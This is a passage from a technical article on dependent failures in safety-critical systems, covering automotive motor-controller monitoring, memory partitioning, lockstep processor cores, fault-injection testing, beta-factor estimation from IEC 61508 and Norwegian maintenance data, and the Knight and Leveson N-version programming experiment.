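Finally, the chip needs a way to stop the motor that doesn't pass through the processor. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's commentary on the concept's guidelines, the system should test the redundant shut-off paths in each driving cycle. Otherwise, a switch stuck closed might go unnoticed for years, until the controller failed as well. Testing limits the car's exposure to one drive at most. The guidelines also require the shut-off paths to withstand a drifting power supply and call for robust, simple monitoring of the main processor.

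The developer's record might then look like this:

| Shared | What could defeat both | Measure | Test | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | Calculation error | Questions from a separate chip | Corrupt an answer | Errors that no question exercises |
| Clock | Running slow | Separate clock for the monitoring chip | Slow the main clock | Heat that affects both clocks |
| Supply | Overvoltage | Separate regulators and voltage monitoring | Raise and lower the voltage | One car battery feeding both |
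| Shut-off switch | Stuck closed | Second path, tested at every start | Hold one switch closed | Both paths failing during one drive |
| Pedal reference | Drift | A regulator for each sensor | Shift one reference | Both sensors on one pedal |
| Specification | Wrong torque limit | Separate derivation of the limit | Compare with trials in the car | A mistake that both derivations make |

A developer can't reuse the engine concept in another application and assume that its safety argument still holds. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), another engineer's summary, reports that the concept rates the prevention of unintended acceleration at ASIL B. The concept rates missing acceleration at only QM, which explains why the monitor may cut torque freely. The electric car's requirement is ASIL D. *EGAS Architecture Concept* recommends the three-level design for ASIL B and below, and prefers two processing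 units with diagnostics for ASIL C and D. Texas Instruments likewise allows reuse outside engine management only if the concept suits the new application's environment and timing, among other conditions.

### Deciding whether the remainder is acceptable

Some entries in the last column are easy to defend. For example, if the battery fails, the motor loses power too, and the car coasts. Others depend on judgement, such as how likely two people are to derive the same wrong torque limit. VDA lists subjectivity among the limits of the method, along with the difficulty of choosing the right level of detail. Engineers lose track of an analysis that is too detailed, and they may overlook a critical cause if it is too coarse.

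Young and Walker (2018) consider the acceptability of dependent failures hard to quantify, and propose a grading system with a pass criterion for each ASIL. They keep the grade out of failure-rate calculations because many of the decisions concern software or the system as a whole, where faults are systematic. They also note that companies often adapt products they didn't originally design to ISO 26262, in which case the assessor has to concentrate on the safety mechanisms the company has added. A grading system could make assessors more consistent with one another. Somebody would have to compare the grades with failures on the road to find out whether designs with better grades have fewer shared failures.

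A company that sells a chip or a software component doesn't know what its customer will connect to it. Chonnad and colleagues describe how the supplier lists in the safety manual, as an "assumption of use", any protection that the customer must provide, such as an external voltage monitor. If the customer overlooks an assumption, the independence that the supplier argued for may not exist in the finished car.

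### Partitioning memory and processor time

In the motor example, Levels 1 and 2 run on the same chip, so the developer has to keep an error in the control program from corrupting the monitoring program. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, distinguishes preventing such interference from detecting it and limiting the damage. Detection is enough if the system can still reach a safe state in time.

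Systems usually prevent memory interference with a memory protection unit, hardware that checks each access against the regions open to the running program. If the control program tries to write to the monitor's data, the hardware blocks the write. The operating system changes the permitted regions whenever it switches programs, which takes some processing time. ZVEI describes this protection as typically required at ASIL C and D, and useful or even necessary at lower levels.

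A cheaper method is to store important values twice, the second time with every bit inverted. A limit of 150 is 10010110 in binary, and its inverse is 01101001. If a stray write changes the first copy to 200, the second is no longer its inverse, and the monitor can reject the value when it reads it. This check detects corruption only after it has happened, so it has to run soon enough to prevent harm.

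A program can also interfere with another by using up processor time. Suppose an error makes the control program's interrupts (signals that make the processor drop its current task) arrive ten times as often as they should. The monitor may then miss its deadline even though its memory is intact. The operating system can give the monitor's interrupts a higher priority, or check that the others arrive at the expected rate. A watchdog that accepts a signal only within a set time window can detect delays. The strongest method ZVEI lists is to check the order of the program's steps, with time stamps, which can also reveal errors in the program's logic.

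Messages between programs need protection too. ZVEI's worked example is a steering-column lock, which must not engage while the car is moving. A false speed of zero would engage the lock on the road, so the software accepts a zero only if a checksum and a sequence counter show that the message arrived intact. A checksum can't detect a speed that the sender measured wrongly, so the analysis also requires the sender to supply the signal at ASIL D.

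A barrier of this kind is itself a shared element, because both programs rely on the memory protection unit and on the part of the operating system that configures it. ZVEI therefore requires the developer to build the separating mechanism to the highest ASIL of any software requirement on that control unit. Developing all the software to that level avoids the need for a barrier, but ZVEI points out that even ASIL software can contain errors, and nothing in such a design stops them from spreading.

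### Lockstep cores

Chipmakers often duplicate a processor core and run the two copies in lockstep. Both cores execute the same instructions while a comparator checks that their outputs match. This defends well against a random fault in one core, but lockstep cores are difficult to analyse for dependent failures because they share the same silicon, power supply and design.

*SafeLS* (2023), which presents a lockstep version of an open-source processor core, explains how comparing two cores' results can fail to reveal an error. If the cores are in the same electrical state at every moment, a disturbance in the clock or power supply can cause the same error in both, and the comparator receives matching wrong results. Designers counter this by making the cores differ internally while they run the same program.

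One way to keep a shared fault from causing the same error in both cores is to delay the second core. *SYNFI* (2022) describes this arrangement in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Suppose the delay is two clock cycles and each core executes one instruction per cycle. A brief glitch that hits the first core at instruction 100 hits the second at instruction 98. The two errors will probably differ, and the comparator will detect the mismatch.

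*SafeLS* goes further, claiming that with such diversity, a fault affecting both cores cannot produce identical errors. This claim seems too strong for longer disturbances. If the supply voltage sags for 1,000 cycles, both cores execute nearly all the same instructions at the same low voltage. The slowest circuit in one core is probably also the slowest in the other, so both may fail on the same instruction. A voltage monitor that stops the chip before its circuits become unreliable handles this case better than a delay does.

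The comparator also needs attention because both cores depend on it. *SYNFI* analysed OpenTitan's circuit before manufacture, assuming that an attacker had already flipped one bit in the main core's instruction address but not in the second core's. The circuit raised an error, which also confirmed that the design software had not removed the redundant logic, as such software may do when it simplifies a circuit. But a single additional fault could suppress the alarm.

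An attacker can aim for that second fault, whereas two unrelated accidents seldom coincide. The finding still matters for safety, because a failure in the alarm circuit can go unnoticed until the alarm is needed. The usual precaution is to feed the comparator a deliberate mismatch, for example whenever the car starts, and check that the alarm responds.

A delay between the two lockstep cores, however long, does not help against a design error. Chonnad and colleagues note that a systematic error can affect both the primary and the redundant core. Lockstep therefore supports a claim about random faults within one core. A developer who wants to claim that two programs are independent needs other evidence.

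### Searching by place, event and shared error

Engineers who start from a fault tree or a circuit diagram can miss dependencies that exist only in the finished machine. Two wires may be far apart on the diagram but lie in the same bundle in the car. Aircraft developers address this problem with the three common-cause analyses in ARP4761A, and carmakers can use all three.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers divide the aircraft into compartments and examine what is installed in each one, whatever system it belongs to. They check the spacing between parts and ask whether a leak or burst pipe in one system could damage its neighbours. They also consider what a mechanic might break or connect wrongly while reaching for something else. The analysis starts with drawings and continues on the real aircraft. In the electric car, engineers using this method might find that a coolant hose runs directly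 above both the main processor and the monitoring chip.

A particular-risk analysis starts from one event, often outside the systems under study, and traces its effects. For a bursting engine, engineers work out the paths that fragments could take and list everything each path would cut. If one path crosses both channels of the flight controls, they can move or shield one channel. Other events include fire, lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres. For the car, the obvious events to analyse are a flood and a front-end collision.

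Common-mode analysis is the closest of the three to the automotive method. The engineers check whether the events below each AND gate in the fault trees are independent, considering errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. For example, they would ask whether one technician calibrates both pedal sensors.

The overlap between the three analyses is useful. An engineer working from the fault tree may never think about the coolant hose, which a colleague inspecting the compartment will see, but the inspection cannot reveal a shared compiler.

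### Testing for shared failures

After the analysis, engineers try to make the two elements fail together. VDA lists help in designing these tests among the benefits of the method, because the analysis identifies the shared resources into which testers should inject errors. In fault injection, testers introduce a fault and observe how the system responds. They can do this in a simulation of the chip, with software that changes bits in memory, or by disturbing the real hardware. Before each test, they need to state the expected reaction and how quickly it must occur.

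For the motor controller and its monitor, the main tests would be these:

- **Supply.** Lower the voltage slowly, then in short dips of varying depth, and raise it above the normal range. The slow descent is important because a processor may calculate wrongly in the narrow range just above the voltage at which it resets.
- **Clock.** Slow the processor's clock, speed it up and stop it. The monitoring chip should cut the motor's power each time the clock leaves its permitted range.
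- **Overload.** Flood the communication bus with messages and trigger interrupts at the highest possible rate, while measuring whether the monitoring program still meets its deadlines.
- **Corruption.** Replace the control program with one that tries to overwrite the monitor's memory, switch off its interrupts and hold on to resources that both programs need. The system must block each attempt or detect it in time.

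If the processor has lockstep cores, the testers should also record whether the comparator raised an alarm during the supply and clock tests. A developer shouldn't assume that a comparator alone will catch a disturbance that reaches both cores.

Tests of the whole system can give a misleading pass if the testers look only at whether the motor stops. Suppose they slow the clock and the motor stops because the control program has crashed. The monitoring chip may have done nothing. The testers need to record which element cut the power and repeat the test with the other shut-off path disabled.

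### Why a passed test does not prove independence

A single test in which both elements fail refutes a claim of independence, but passing a thousand tests doesn't establish it, partly because there are so many possible faults. Consider a chip with 100,000 storage bits running a program that repeats every million clock cycles. Testers could flip any bit in any cycle, which gives 100 billion single faults. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about three years. A dip in the supply voltage can upset many bits at once, in far more combinations than anyone could test.

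Testers can take a random sample instead. If p is the probability that an injected fault defeats both elements, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 tests without a joint failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound applies only to the kind of fault they sampled. Flipping 3,000 bits provides no information about overvoltage, and a voltage test on a new chip doesn't show how it will behave after ten years of heat and vibration.

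The tests can also miss the same causes as the analysis. If the engineers never thought of the coolant hose, it won't be on the list of initiators, and testers who work from that list won't spray water on the circuit boards. Chonnad and colleagues mention verification with random inputs alongside directed tests. This helps within a simulation, but it only varies the simulated signals, so it will never include a leaking hose. People who took no part in the analysis are more likely to think of initiators that aren't on the list.

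Errors in the specification are even harder to find by testing. For the factory motor with the wrong speed limit, the testers will probably take their expected result from the same faulty specification and mark the test as passed when the monitor does not intervene. To find this fault, somebody has to work out a safe speed from the danger to the operator's hands and compare it with the specified limit.

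## Estimating shared failures with the beta factor

After a dependent failure analysis, two channels still share some things, such as a building and the people who maintain them. IEC 61508 requires developers to account for the resulting shared failures in the hardware failure rate, but few people can say how often heat, a bad batch of capacitors or a careless technician will disable both channels. Engineers therefore put known shared parts, such as a common power supply, into the fault tree as separate events, and cover everything else with a single fraction, the beta factor.

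The model comes from the nuclear industry. *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) traces it to Karl Fleming's 1974 report at General Atomics, a US nuclear company.

### Splitting the failure rate

Let λ be the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without any self-test revealing the fault. The model splits this rate into two parts:

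λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model divides a channel's failures into those that affect that channel alone and those that also disable the other channel. Beta is the fraction in the second group. Suppose that valves installed in pairs have failed 200 times, and that 20 of those failures come from ten cases in which both valves of a pair failed for the same reason. Beta is then 20/200, or 10%.

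Fleming's example was a pair of diesel generators at a nuclear plant, either of which could supply the power needed. He used US operating data to set a total failure rate of one per 1,000 hours and a beta of 13.3%. In a 100-hour run, the chance that both generators fail is about 0.7% from separate causes and about 1.3% from a shared cause. A shared failure is therefore the more likely way to lose both, although shared failures make up fewer than one in seven of each generator's failures.

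The model works best for channels of the same type. Suppose a controller fails dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour and its monitor at 10⁻⁷. Applying a beta of 10% to the controller's rate gives 10⁻⁶ shared failures per hour, which is impossible because it is ten times the monitor's total rate. For unlike devices, the engineer has to specify which device's rate beta applies to, and the shared rate can't exceed the lower of the two devices' rates.

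### Two monitors and a yearly test

Suppose the factory fits two identical monitors to its motor, and either can cut the power. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system, or 1oo2, because one working channel out of two is enough. The motor rarely exceeds its speed limit, so the important quantity is the probability that both monitors are out of action when it does. This is the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Its average over time is approximately

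PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

where

- λ is one monitor's rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests it, per hour;
- τ is the time between tests, in hours;
- β is the fraction of those failures that also disable the other monitor.

For the second term, the probability that a shared failure has occurred by time t after a test is about βλt. This rises steadily from zero to βλτ just before the next test, so its average is βλτ/2. For the first term, the probability that each monitor has failed for its own reasons is about (1 − β)λt, and the probability that both have is the square of this. The average of t² between 0 and τ is τ²/3, so the first term is ((1 − β)λτ)²/3.

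(Squaring one monitor's average probability would give a quarter instead of a third. That is too low, because both monitors are most likely to have failed at the same moment, just before the yearly test.)

The approximation holds when λτ is much smaller than 1. It also assumes that every test is perfect and every repair is immediate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the longer formula from IEC 61508-6, which includes repair times and the failures that self-tests detect. Detected failures have their own beta because a self-test may reveal the first failure in time for someone to repair it before the second occurs. The longer formula reduces to the approximation when there are no detected failures and repairs take no time.

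Now let λ be 10⁻⁶ per hour (one dangerous failure in about 114 years), let the factory test both monitors once a year, so that τ is 8,760 hours, and let β be 5%:

- Independent failures: (0.95 × 0.00876)²/3 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵
- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.00876/2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

The sum is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in roughly 4,100 demands. Shared causes make up nine-tenths of it, although 95% of each monitor's failures are independent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on beta:

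| Beta | Independent part | Shared part | PFD | SIL range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| 1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| 5% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 40% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

The last column gives the SIL range for random hardware failure only; a SIL also has other requirements. A single monitor has a PFD of λτ/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the range for SIL 2. With no shared failures, adding a second monitor would reduce the PFD by a factor of about 170. At a beta of 5% the factor is 18, and at 40% it is only 2.5.

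The factory can halve the shared term, without buying anything or running more tests, by testing one monitor in January and the other in July. A shared failure then stays hidden for at most six months, provided that a technician who finds a fault in one monitor immediately checks the other.

### The IEC 61508-6 checklist

Few companies have enough failure records to calculate beta as Fleming did. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 offers a checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions instead. They fall into eight groups:

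- physical separation of the channels
- diversity and redundancy
- complexity and maturity of the design
- analysis of the design and feedback from past failures
- procedures and human interface
- competence, training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

Each "yes" earns points in two columns, X and Y. The number depends on whether the question concerns the logic (the part that processes the signals) or the sensors and final elements. A final element is the device that carries out the safety action, such as a valve or a contactor. The questions on separation, which Govardhan Rao reproduces, earn these points:

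| Measure | Logic (X + Y) | Sensors and final elements (X + Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic channels on separate circuit boards | 3.0 + 1.0 | – |
| Logic channels physically separate, e.g. in separate cabinets | 2.5 + 0.5 | – |
| Sensor or actuator electronics on separate circuit boards | – | 2.5 + 1.5 |
| The same electronics indoors and in separate cabinets | – | 2.5 + 0.5 |
| Signal cables on separate routes throughout | 1.5 + 1.5 | 1.0 + 2.0 |

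For hidden failures, the engineer simply adds up all the X and Y points. For failures that self-tests detect, the X points count for more, depending on how much the self-tests cover and how often they run. The total then leads to one of four values of beta:

| Total score | Logic | Sensors and final elements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to under 70 | 2% | 5% |
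| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

The higher values for sensors and final elements make sense because these devices are often exposed to salt, sand and vibration in the plant, while the logic is housed in a cabinet.

The four steps make the method rather coarse. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, object that better separation alone may not change beta. A logic system with 46 points still has a beta of 2% after earning all ten points for separation, while one with 44 points drops from 5% to 2% when the developer moves its channels into separate cabinets. According to the 61508 Association, many engineers skip the evaluation and use the most conservative values.

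### Three channels, and the alpha factor

Beta describes a pair of channels, so other arrangements need a correction. Process plants often use two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, where the system acts when at least two of three sensors detect danger, so one false reading doesn't shut the plant down. But losing any two sensors disables the protection, and three sensors form three pairs. IEC 61508-6 therefore multiplies beta by 1.5. For a one-out-of-three system, which fails only if all three channels fail, it halves beta.

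The 61508 Association works through an example of a system that protects a process plant from overpressure. Three pressure sensors vote two-out-of-three, and either of two valves can shut off the flow. With a beta of 10% for the sensors and valves, the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. Applying the correction to the sensors and their input modules lowers this to 717. The logic contributes only about 0.15% of the total PFD, so raising its beta from 2% to 5% would hardly alter the result. The valves contribute four-fifths of the total, so an error in their beta would change the result much more.

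Imperfect tests affect the risk reduction factor more than the voting correction does here. If the yearly test reveals only 85% of the valves' hidden faults and 90% of the sensors', the factor falls to 295.

A shared failure often disables only some of the channels in a group, such as two out of four. The basic beta-factor model assumes that it always disables all of them. For larger groups, the alpha-factor model counts these partial failures separately. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) defines an alpha factor as the fraction of failure events in which a shared cause disables a given number of the redundant components.

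Suppose that in 100 failure events among groups of three sensors, 95 involve one failed sensor, three involve two and two involve all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. These events include 107 sensor failures, 12 of them in shared events, so beta is about 11%. The basic beta-factor model would assume that all 12 occurred in events that disabled the whole group, but only six did. Analysts using alpha factors avoid this error, but they need enough data to estimate a separate fraction for each number of failures.

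### What Norwegian maintenance records contain

The largest test of these assumptions outside the nuclear industry comes from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, some offshore and some onshore, covering three to four years of operation at each. SINTEF's researchers and each installation's specialists went through every notification together in meetings of three to five days. They looked for dangerous failures that no self-test had revealed, and checked whether several devices of one type had failed from the same root cause.

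| Equipment | Devices | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in shared events | Beta in SINTEF's 2013 handbook | New beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
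| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process sensors | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The new betas are two to four times the old ones, which came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear figures. All the new betas are above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give. For the two motor monitors, replacing a beta of 5% with one of 12% would raise the PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴.

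An average can be badly wrong for a particular site. For shutdown valves, the estimates ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At one site, every hidden fire damper failure was part of a shared event, while some sites had no shared events for certain types of equipment.

Many causes were mundane. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. Somebody had installed 11 valves that open on failure instead of valves that close. Nine level sensors used a measuring principle that didn't suit their tanks, and three pressure sensors had their measuring range set the wrong way round. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together, apparently for lack of lubrication. The same six failed again two years later, and nobody investigated the cause further.

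For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of the shared-failure problem to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modification, and 20% to the environment. For pressure sensors, they attribute the largest share, 40%, to operation and maintenance, and 25% to design. These percentages are partly subjective because the reviewers also gave some weight to single failures that could have spread to other devices.

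### How the counting affects beta

The estimate for the level sensors depends heavily on the method. The sensors had 54 hidden failures, 13 of them in three shared events involving nine, two and two sensors. The simplest estimate is 13/54, or 24%. This is probably too high for a redundant pair, because the nine sensors didn't all back each other up. A second method counts each shared event as if it had disabled exactly two sensors, which gives 6/47, or 13%.

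A third method estimates the chance that, when one sensor has failed, another particular sensor in its group has failed too. This requires knowing the size of the groups, which the records don't include. Hauge and colleagues assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event, and got 18%. With groups of 20, the same formula would give 7%. They settled on 15% for all process sensors.

Deciding what to count also takes judgement. The reviewers left out 34 failures of an outdated type of flame detector at one installation, though they acknowledged that these could count as one shared failure from poor design. Including them would have raised the simple estimate for fire detectors from 29% to 54%. For pressure safety valves, seven of the 11 shared events had no recorded cause and were known only as cases where neighbouring valves had failed together. At some sites, technicians tested these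 valves by listening for them to open. In noisy places they sometimes couldn't hear whether a valve had opened, so they recorded a failure as a precaution.

Hauge and colleagues counted two valves that failed together anywhere on a site as a shared failure, even if neither was a backup for the other, which tends to make beta too high. But they generally left out shared failures that were found in different tests, which makes it too low. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The finding that shared failures are more common than designers had assumed is more reliable, because even the lowest of the three estimates is above the old handbook value in all seven equipment groups.

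### The nuclear databases

Nuclear operators have collected data on shared failures for much longer. The International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange began in 1994, and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has run it since 1998. By 2014 it covered events from nine countries. Its members record each event's root cause, its coupling factor and how it was discovered, and publish studies of particular components, such as check valves and level sensors. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate compiled a smaller collection in 1992, with about 200 events involving safety and relief valves in boiling water reactors.

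Pooling is necessary because shared failures are rare. In the example of the two monitors, they occur 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in about 2,300 years. A company with 1,000 such pairs would see one every two or three years. Even the SINTEF review, with some 14,000 devices, found only 55 shared events in the groups listed above.

The Swedish analysts sorted their events into complete common-cause failures, potential ones and recurring faults. Separating out the potential failures is useful because they can reveal a shared weakness before it disables a whole group. Hauge and colleagues also recorded potential shared failures, such as a valve that had rusted where others of its type were equally exposed. They used these to study causes but did not count them when estimating beta.

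Engineers in other industries can't simply borrow nuclear figures, because reactor operators use different equipment, tests and maintenance rules. The eightfold spread among shutdown valves within one industry suggests how far off a borrowed value could be.

### Is the checklist too strict or too lenient?

Hauge and colleagues conclude that the checklist's upper limit of 10% may be too low for some sites and several types of equipment. By contrast, Govardhan Rao reports that Alstom, which makes trains and railway signalling, finds the checklist's betas too conservative, so that some systems miss their required SIL and need extra safety measures that the actual risk may not justify.

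The disagreement may come partly from differences in equipment. SINTEF studied sensors, valves and dampers, but left out logic, which railway signalling depends on heavily, because the sites didn't label its components well enough. But Alstom also saves money if beta is lower, and lacks the failure data it would need to calculate beta directly.

The best railway evidence so far doesn't support a lower beta. Govardhan Rao, who works at Alstom, and two co-authors searched the company's safety reports from 2020 to 2024 and found 30 common-cause events. Most had operational causes, but most of the points on the checklist are for design measures. A system with no defences against operational causes could still get a beta of 1% for logic and 2% for sensors and final elements. The checklist therefore looks too lenient for the failures that railways mostly have. However, we can't determine what beta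 should be from these 30 events without a count of the independent failures over the same period.

### Objections to a single number

Because shared failures are rare, a company can seldom check its own beta. If each dangerous failure has a 10% chance of being shared, a site with ten recorded failures has about a 35% chance that none of them was shared. Hauge and colleagues suggest giving weight to both the design value and the site's own experience. Ten years without a shared failure would then lower the estimate of beta somewhat, but not to zero.

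Beta also doesn't show how the failures happen. During a fire at one Norwegian installation, several shutdown valves closed too slowly. They shared a hydraulic unit that technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. An engineer who knows about the unit can add it to the fault tree and specify a test after each overhaul. Only raising beta from 5% to 12% would increase the estimated probability of shared failures without identifying what to repair.

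The formula can show a drop in shared failures that hasn't happened. The shared rate is βλ, so if the developer buys monitors that fail half as often and keeps the same beta, the calculated shared rate also halves. But better monitors don't stop a technician from miscalibrating both. In the first section's example, an overvoltage on a common supply caused a tenth of each device's failures. If the developer halved the other failures and left the supply alone, the overvoltage would cause about 18% of the remaining failures. Beta should then rise, but the formula doesn't adjust it.

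The checklist is also aimed at hardware. Separate cabinets and cable routes don't protect against an error in a specification. Experiments on coincident software faults, described in the next section, are a better guide to how often separately written programs fail together. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed beta factors for AI reviewers. Govardhan Rao and colleagues add that the standard doesn't explain how its authors chose the points, has few questions about human factors and lacks questions specific to programmable controllers.

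### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of the method don't claim that it gives the true failure probability. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) describe such results as a basis for comparing designs and tracking reliability in operation. They also value the exercise because it makes designers and maintenance staff think about how the system could fail.

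Leaving beta out is the same as setting it to zero, which in the worked example makes the system look almost ten times better than it does with a beta of 5%. A more elaborate model may not help much. In SINTEF's experience, the choice of model usually changes the result by a few per cent and occasionally by 30 to 40%, whereas failure rates for the same equipment can differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred between sources. Engineers would therefore do better to look for maintenance records than to estimate extra parameters.

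This is a good defence of using beta to choose between similar designs. It is weaker when a developer uses the result to claim a SIL, because each SIL has fixed numerical limits. In the worked example, the two monitors fall in the SIL 4 range with a beta of 1% but in the SIL 3 range with a beta of 5%. A sensor system's checklist score can change its beta from one of these values to the other without anyone having observed a shared failure. A careful developer would at least calculate the result for a range of betas and check whether the claim still holds at the higher ones.

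### Proposals for better checklists

Hauge and colleagues drew up separate checklists for different types of equipment, based on the failures they had found. For shutdown valves, the user starts with the average beta of 12%. Each question has a weight that reflects its importance in the failure records. Closing time, a frequent problem, has 15% of the total weight. The user then adjusts each weight by judging the site's defences. A defence with a documented strong effect multiplies the weight by 0.1, an average one leaves it unchanged, and having no defence triples it. In their worked example, the adjusted weights add up to 0.79, and multiplying the 12% average by this total gives a beta of 9.5%.

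A site with no defences would get a beta factor of 36%, close to the 40% at the worst installation. The resulting range is wider and more realistic than the IEC checklist allows. However, the weights are based partly on the reviewers' judgement and on only 12 shared failures among shutdown valves.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues extend the IEC list with 33 questions, mostly on human factors and programmable controllers, and sort the resulting 70 into ten groups. A group scores 1 if the system meets every point in it, 5 if it meets at least half and 10 if it meets fewer. The user also rates the company's safety culture as strong, moderate or poor, which sets the highest possible beta at 10%, 20% or 30%. Beta is this maximum multiplied by the total score and divided by 100.

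In the method's example, a set of three pressure sensors is rated weak in two groups, middling in seven and strong in one. The score is 20 + 35 + 1 = 56, which gives a beta of 5.6% if the company has a strong safety culture and 16.8% if the assessor rates the culture as poor. That one judgement affects beta more than almost any change to the equipment, and a company assessing itself has a reason to be generous. However, the calculation is transparent, and companies can add questions about new technology.

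Neither the new questions nor the safety-culture ratings have been compared with failure records yet. Govardhan Rao also describes a 2024 proposal by Park, Park and Lee that adds questions on digital technology to the IEC list and takes the values for those questions from failures at nuclear plants. Those values at least come from real events, but a chemical works or a railway would again be using values from another industry. Govardhan Rao plans a pilot study of the extended checklist on railway systems.

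## Separately written software: theory and experiments

The IEC checklist is aimed at hardware. To guard against an error in a program, developers can have a second team write a second program. N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, extends this idea to several teams, which each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The system then runs all the programs on the same input and uses the majority answer.

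The case for using separately written programs rests on multiplying probabilities. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The answer mattered because Airbus and the Swedish railways already used pairs of programs, and some proponents argued that each program in a set could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One had even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

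The two researchers had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To do this, it checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false results for each input.

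Knight and Leveson gave the programs in their experiment a fair chance to fail independently. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and they told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set of tests for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already come through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

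Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs.

To see how many joint failures independence predicts, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The probability that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). With P₁ as the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is

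P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that re-analyses the data, puts the expected number at 127 inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of tests and K is the number on which at least two programs failed. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The result was 100.51.

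Many of these inputs defeated more than two programs:

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some pairs of programs shared many of their failures. In a million tests, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. Program 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure. Using program 20 as a backup for program 8 would not have helped on any of the inputs where program 8 failed.

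### The students' mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and by their preliminary analysis about half involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. The cosines of small angles are very close together (the cosine of 0° is 1 and the cosine of 1° is 0.99985), so the programs gave the wrong answer in borderline cases.

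Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed on all 37 inputs that made the second one fail.

Programs with the same mistake don't always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Different mistakes can also cause joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. These faults were connected by what the programs had to calculate for the particular input.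 A reviewer who only searches two programs for matching errors will therefore underestimate how often they fail together.

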